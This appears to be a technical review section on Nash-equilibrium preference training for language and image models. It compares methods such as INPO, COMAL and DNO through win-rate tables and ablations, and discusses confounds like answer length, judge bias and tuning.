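Models trained towards the Nash policy usually beat both their starting models and models trained once on a fixed set of comparisons. Their lead over reward-based methods that keep collecting new comparisons is smaller and less consistent. The main experiments provide little evidence about cycles, because the training signal in three of the six could not contain a cycle.

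Five of the six papers trained language models, and the sixth trained image generators. Where the table gives two figures, each is a length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 against a fixed opponent (GPT-4 Turbo for INPO, GPT-4o for DNO).

| Method | Model trained | Compared with | Test judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash-MD | Summariser | Reward-trained model | PaLM 2 Large | Wins 59.8% |
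| INPO | Llama 3 8B | Iterative DPO | GPT-4 Turbo | 42.6% against 28.5% |
| COMAL | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Iterative IPO | Training judge | Wins 60.2% |
| COMAL | Qwen2.5-7B | Iterative IPO | Training judge | Wins 56.9% |
| Nash Prox | Gemma 3 4B | Online DPO | Gemma 3 27B | Wins 53.4% |
| DNO, re-implemented | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Starting model | GPT-4o | 45.3% against 31.7% |
| DNO, re-implemented | Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | Starting model | GPT-4o | 18.4% against 6.8% |

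### The opponent during training

The earliest of these experiments, from 2023, used text summarisation. Nash-MD's developers started every method from the same supervised model and had PaLM 2 Large, a Google language model, compare the summaries. Nash-MD trains the policy against a blend of its current version and the starting model. The developers tried eight weights for this blend, from pure self-play to always facing the starting model.

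| Weight on the starting model | Wins against reward-trained model | Wins against starting model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (self-play) | 48.9% | 98.3% |
| 0.125 | 59.8% | 98.2% |
| 0.25 | 51.9% | 98.9% |
| 0.375 | 56.1% | 98.7% |
| 0.5 | 50.1% | 98.5% |
| 0.625 | 43.6% | 98.2% |
| 0.75 | 28.4% | 96.5% |
| 1 (best response) | 14.8% | 94.3% |

The best blend won 59.8% of comparisons with the reward-trained model, but blends at the next two weights won only 51.9% and 56.1%, so part of that lead may come from picking the best of several runs. The developers said that a fair comparison was difficult because the reward-trained model had learned from a different judge. They also had not tuned the methods carefully, and did not present the result as evidence that one approach was better.

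Best response, which always trains against the starting model, did worst. It beat the starting model less often than any other method did, including the reward-trained model (99.0%), even though it was trained to do exactly that. This is probably because a weak opponent soon loses almost every comparison, and the results then no longer distinguish good summaries from better ones. A stronger opponent would therefore help even if preferences followed a perfect ranking.

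PaLM 2's judgments contain a cycle among three of the trained models, though the margins are so small that they could easily be noise. The reward-trained model beats self-play 51.1% of the time, self-play beats one version of Nash-EMA 51.2% of the time, and that version beats the reward-trained model 51.0% of the time.

### Separating the judge from the algorithm

The INPO paper trained Llama 3 8B for three rounds with each of two judges, a Bradley–Terry reward model and a pairwise model. It also ran iterative DPO with each judge, which lets readers separate the effect of the judge from that of the algorithm.

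| Training judge | Method | AlpacaEval 2.0 (%) | Arena-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Starting model | 16.0 | 10.2 |
| Reward model | Iterative DPO | 28.3 | 24.2 |
| Reward model | INPO | 37.6 | 34.7 |
| Pairwise model | Iterative DPO | 28.5 | 29.6 |
| Pairwise model | SPPO | 32.8 | 29.2 |
| Pairwise model | INPO | 42.6 | 37.8 |

Switching from iterative DPO to INPO adds between 8.2 and 14.1 points, while switching from the reward model to the pairwise model adds between 0.2 and 5.4. A reward model cannot express a cycle, so non-transitive preferences cannot explain INPO's 9.3-point lead on AlpacaEval with that judge. The loss may explain it, since INPO's loss sets a finite target for the gap between the two responses, while DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap widens. The penalty that keeps the policy close to the starting model seems to matter less, because removing it lowered INPO's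 score by only 1.0 point with the pairwise model and 2.2 with the reward model.

The smaller gain from the pairwise judge may not come from cycles either, since pairwise judges are somewhat more accurate on ordinary comparisons. INPO's lead also shrinks on tests that don't use a judge's preferences. On six academic benchmarks, including tests of mathematics and general knowledge, it averaged 60.0, compared with 58.8 for iterative DPO and 55.5 for the starting model.

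### Training signals that cannot contain a cycle

To simulate a divided population, Liu and colleagues trained COMAL on the average of two Bradley–Terry reward models, r₁ and r₂. Let d₁ and d₂ be the two reward differences between y and y'. The judge's preference is then

P(y ≻ y') = ½ σ(d₁) + ½ σ(d₂).

This average generally doesn't fit any single Bradley–Terry model, but it can't produce a cycle among responses. P is above one half exactly when σ(d₁) > 1 − σ(d₂). The right side equals σ(−d₂), and σ is increasing, so the condition is d₁ + d₂ > 0. The judge therefore favours the response with the higher total reward, r₁ + r₂.

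On each prompt, the response with the highest total reward, r₁ + r₂, beats all the others, so the Nash policy always gives it (apart from ties). A policy that maximised this total as a single reward would do the same. The experiment can therefore show whether COMAL trains more stably than other methods, but not whether it handles cycles better. Averaging three reward models would have made cycles possible, just as three voters can produce Condorcet's paradox.

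DNO's practical version also excludes cycles, because its annotator gives each response a single rating.

The image experiment has the same limitation. In *Towards General Preference Alignment*, Hu, Bai and colleagues (2026) adapted INPO to Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, two open models that generate images from text. The current model produced eight images for each prompt, and five scoring models ranked them. The images with the best and worst average ranks became the winner and loser of the training pair. An average rank is a Borda score, here with the five scoring models as voters. Their rankings could form a majority cycle, but averaging removes it before training starts.

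INPO and COMAL also trained on the best and worst of several samples. This departs from INPO's derivation, which assumes that samples are independent and that winners are drawn according to the preference probability. For this reason, Hu and colleagues replaced INPO's squared loss with a logistic one. One of their measures was CLIP, which scores how well an image matches its text. On CLIP, their model beat the original 60.3% of the time with the logistic loss and 54.8% with the squared one.

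### Reward-based methods with fresh samples

A fair test of the equilibrium objective compares it with a reward-based method that uses the same judge and also learns from fresh samples. The comparison by Tiapkin and colleagues comes close. They trained Gemma 3 4B with Nash Prox, online DPO and online IPO, using a 2-billion-parameter pairwise judge for all three, and then had Gemma 3 27B compare the answers on held-out prompts. Nash Prox won 53.4% of comparisons with online DPO and 56.3% with online IPO. The 99.9% confidence intervals are ±1.7 points, so chance in the test comparisons is unlikely to explain these results.

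Online DPO, which assumes Bradley–Terry, also beat online IPO, which can stop only at the regularised equilibrium, with a win rate of 52.8%. Nash Prox differs from online IPO mainly in its extra penalty for moving away from a slowly updated copy of the model, and Tiapkin and colleagues conclude that this penalty can be valuable. Online DPO had no such penalty, so Nash Prox's lead over it doesn't isolate the effect of the equilibrium objective.

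The image experiment supports a similar reading. In all six combinations of image model and prompt set, Hu and colleagues' method (Diff.-NPO) had an average win rate over the original model that was 1.5 to 5.0 points higher than online DPO's. With SDXL, for example, it reached 77.7% on prompts from Pick-a-Pic, a collection of real users' requests, compared with 74.2% for online DPO. But Hu and colleagues scored these results with the same five models they used to choose the training pairs. On CLIP, Diff.-NPO did worse than online DPO on all three SDXL prompt sets.

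Online DPO is a special case of Diff.-NPO in which the loss measures each change in the model relative to the starting model alone. At the other extreme, the loss uses only the previous round's model as the reference. Hu and colleagues got the best overall results by weighting the two reference models equally. Online DPO and Diff.-NPO both select pairs by average rank and use a logistic loss, so the improvement comes from changing what the penalty pulls the model towards, not from representing preferences more fully.

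### Fresh samples

Collecting new samples seems to matter more than the choice between online methods. Liu and colleagues compared ordinary IPO, trained on samples from the starting model, with iterative IPO, which draws new samples from the current policy and resets its reference in each round. Both methods used the same loss and judge. Iterative IPO won 79.3% of comparisons against ordinary IPO when the model trained was Llama, and 77.0% when it was Qwen. COMAL beat iterative IPO by much smaller margins, winning 60.2% and 56.9% of comparisons respectively.

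Although iterative IPO circles away from the equilibrium in the three-response game, it produced most of the improvement over one-off training here.

Direct Nash Optimization reports a different check, which trained the starting model on the pairs from all three rounds at once, in shuffled order. The resulting length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 18.6%, compared with 22.6% for training round by round on pairs from the same process and 19.5% for ordinary offline DPO. On MT-Bench, the shuffled version did better than round-by-round training, with 7.70 against 7.48, so the benefit of fresh samples depended on the benchmark.

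### A stronger teacher

The practical version of DNO adds answers from a stronger model to the policy's own samples. With GPT-4 Turbo as the teacher, three rounds of training raised a 7-billion-parameter model from 10.8% to 22.6% on AlpacaEval 2.0. A longer run, with six rounds and about ten times as many prompts, reached 33.1%. But the longer run raised MT-Bench only from 6.88 to 6.97, and in the three-round run accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 63.5% to 54.2%.

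Tsai and colleagues published an independent re-implementation in 2026, with experiments from 2024. They used the roughly 64,000 prompts in UltraFeedback, split evenly across three rounds. For each prompt, the policy wrote five responses and GPT-4o wrote a sixth. GPT-4o then rated all six together on a scale from 0 to 6. In each training pair, the winning response had to be rated at least 5 and the losing one at least two points lower, or one point lower if the policy's response had beaten GPT-4o's. Later rounds also reused some pairs from earlier ones.

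The table gives length-controlled win rates against GPT-4o, with GPT-4o as the judge.

| Round | Llama 3.1 8B | Average characters | Mistral 7B | Average characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 31.7% | 2,237 | 6.8% | 1,375 |
| 1 | 39.0% | 3,281 | 9.9% | 2,424 |
| 2 | 41.6% | 3,626 | 13.6% | 5,365 |
| 3 | 45.3% | 3,786 | 18.4% | 7,506 |

Offline DPO scored 37.0% with Llama and 7.1% with Mistral, so the procedure worked on two new models. Tsai and colleagues then changed one component at a time in separate runs with Llama to see which ones mattered.

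| Version | Length-controlled | Raw win rate | Average characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full procedure | 43.9% | 41.8% | 5,324 |
| No GPT-4o responses | 37.0% | 40.9% | 2,648 |
| GPT-4o's response always wins | 35.2% | 42.0% | 3,207 |
| Only pairs that GPT-4o's response wins | 38.0% | 38.6% | 4,802 |
| No pairs from earlier rounds | 35.0% | 41.6% | 2,489 |
| One policy sample per prompt | 44.9% | 39.7% | 3,251 |

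The last row is the most informative about the equilibrium objective. DNO's theory scores each response by its win rate against the policy's own samples. With one sample per prompt, however, every new pair compared the policy's response with GPT-4o's, never with another of its own. The model scored as well without those comparisons, using only a tenth as many pairs.

Without GPT-4o's responses, the policy trains only on comparisons among its own samples. This version gained 5.3 points over the starting model on the length-controlled measure, compared with 12.2 for the full procedure, so more than half of the gain depended on GPT-4o's responses. The version without pairs from earlier rounds started from a different checkpoint, which makes its result harder to interpret, but it scored 9.9 points lower than a run from that same checkpoint that kept those pairs.

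The teacher's ratings are easier to replace than its answers. The smaller Llama model kept 62% of its length-controlled gain with Llama 3.1 70B as the annotator, and the Mistral model kept 82% with Mistral Large. Tsai and colleagues had no record of which model wrote the teacher's answers in these runs, so they claim only that an open model can do the rating.

### Answer length

Llama's answers became 69% longer over the three rounds, and Mistral's became more than five times as long. GPT-4o's rating instructions did not explicitly control for length, and the reported scores rely on AlpacaEval's correction to remove the judge's bias towards long answers.

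The component tests give reason to doubt that the length correction worked. The raw win rates of the six versions range from 38.6% to 42.0%. None is more than 3.2 points from the full procedure's rate, and the difference between two such rates has a standard error of about 2.5 points. Nearly all the apparent effects come from the length correction.

The correction also gives odd results. The version in which GPT-4o's response always wins and the version with one sample have almost the same average length, yet the correction lowers the first score by 6.8 points and raises the second by 5.2. It uses length differences on each prompt, so versions with equal averages can receive different corrections, but a 12-point gap is larger than any effect the tests were meant to detect. Tsai and colleagues acknowledge that they have not validated the correction for answers this long. The conclusion that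 the teacher's answers provide more than half of the gain rests on these corrected scores, so it remains tentative.

### Tuning and repeat runs

Tsai and colleagues trained each version once. Three of their runs used the full procedure with the same rating margin but different training setups, and they scored 45.3%, 43.9% and 37.7%. The third run capped the number of training steps and used separate code. The gap between the first and third is about as large as the effect of removing a component.

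Learning rates mattered just as much. The two they tried gave win rates that differed by 5 to 10 points against GPT-4-0613, an older opponent. Their versions of SPPO and online DPO, for which they tuned only the learning rate, scored 31.3% and 29.9%, below the starting model. They draw no conclusions about those methods, but a reader who saw only the results table could easily mistake the gap in scores for a 15-point advantage of DNO over online DPO.

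Tuning also makes COMAL's result with Llama harder to interpret. Iterative IPO and INPO did best with a weak penalty on how much the model changed each round, but their performance collapsed after six rounds. A stronger penalty kept them stable for 18 rounds, though they performed less well. Liu and colleagues gave COMAL the weak penalty for the first six rounds and the strong one for the remaining twelve. They compared its final model with the other methods' best models from either fixed setting, so part of the 60.2% may come from switching penalties.

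The Qwen experiment is cleaner because training was stable and all the methods used the same fixed penalty. COMAL won 56.9% of comparisons against iterative IPO and 57.9% against INPO. The standard error for 805 prompts is about 1.7 points, so these leads are unlikely to be due to chance in the test, but they too come from single training runs.

### The test judge and the test opponent

COMAL's win rates are highest when it is evaluated by the same judge used to train it. Using that judge is a reasonable way to test whether an algorithm optimises its objective, but it doesn't show whether other judges would prefer the answers. When Liu and colleagues switched to GPT-4 as the judge, iterative IPO did better than COMAL in three of four comparisons.

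| Starting model | Benchmark | DPO | Iterative IPO | INPO | COMAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | AlpacaEval | 48.6% | 50.6% | 51.6% | 53.5% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Arena-Hard | 33.0% | 43.8% | 41.0% | 41.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | AlpacaEval | 34.8% | 42.9% | 39.8% | 42.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Arena-Hard | 54.3% | 64.5% | 62.2% | 63.0% |

Llama's other abilities declined less under the iterative methods than under DPO. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks, the starting model scored 66.4, COMAL 63.3 and DPO 51.0. On HumanEval, a programming test, they scored 79.2, 77.2 and 65.6 respectively. Iterative IPO did about as well as COMAL on both, so this benefit doesn't require an equilibrium method either.

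The choice of opponent can reverse the ranking of two policies even when the judge stays the same. With Llama and the training judge, COMAL beat IPO, DPO, INPO and iterative IPO in direct comparisons. But it beat the starting model only 90.4% of the time, while the other four beat that model 92.4% to 94.2% of the time. A benchmark that used the starting model as its fixed opponent would have ranked COMAL last of the five. These win rates violate strong stochastic transitivity, though they don't form a cycle. They also support evaluating a policy against several opponents, whatever objective trained it.

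In the main runs of the DNO re-implementation, GPT-4o wrote the teacher's answers, rated the candidates, served as an opponent and judged the test. Tsai and colleagues cite research in which judges favoured models trained on the judges' own outputs. The average bias score was about 24% when the judge and the data source were the same model, and 3% to 9% when they only belonged to the same model family. In their own experiments, replacing GPT-4o with Llama 3.1 70B as the annotator reduced the length-controlled score from 45.3% to 40.1%. This may be because GPT-4o rates more accurately or because it prefers answers that resemble its own.

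High scores on this benchmark are also weak evidence of general quality. The tuned Llama 8B scored above its 70B version and nearly tied GPT-4o, with 388 wins and 416 losses. But SimPO, an offline method that assumes a reward, had already put an 8B Llama above its 70B version on the public AlpacaEval leaderboard, by 44.7% to 34.4%. Another group reached 86.5% with a model that gave the same specially crafted answer to every prompt.

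AI models judged the results of all six experiments, and the language models in the INPO, COMAL, Nash Prox and DNO experiments had at most 8 billion parameters. So the gains don't show that people would prefer the answers, or that the methods would help the much larger models that commercial developers release.
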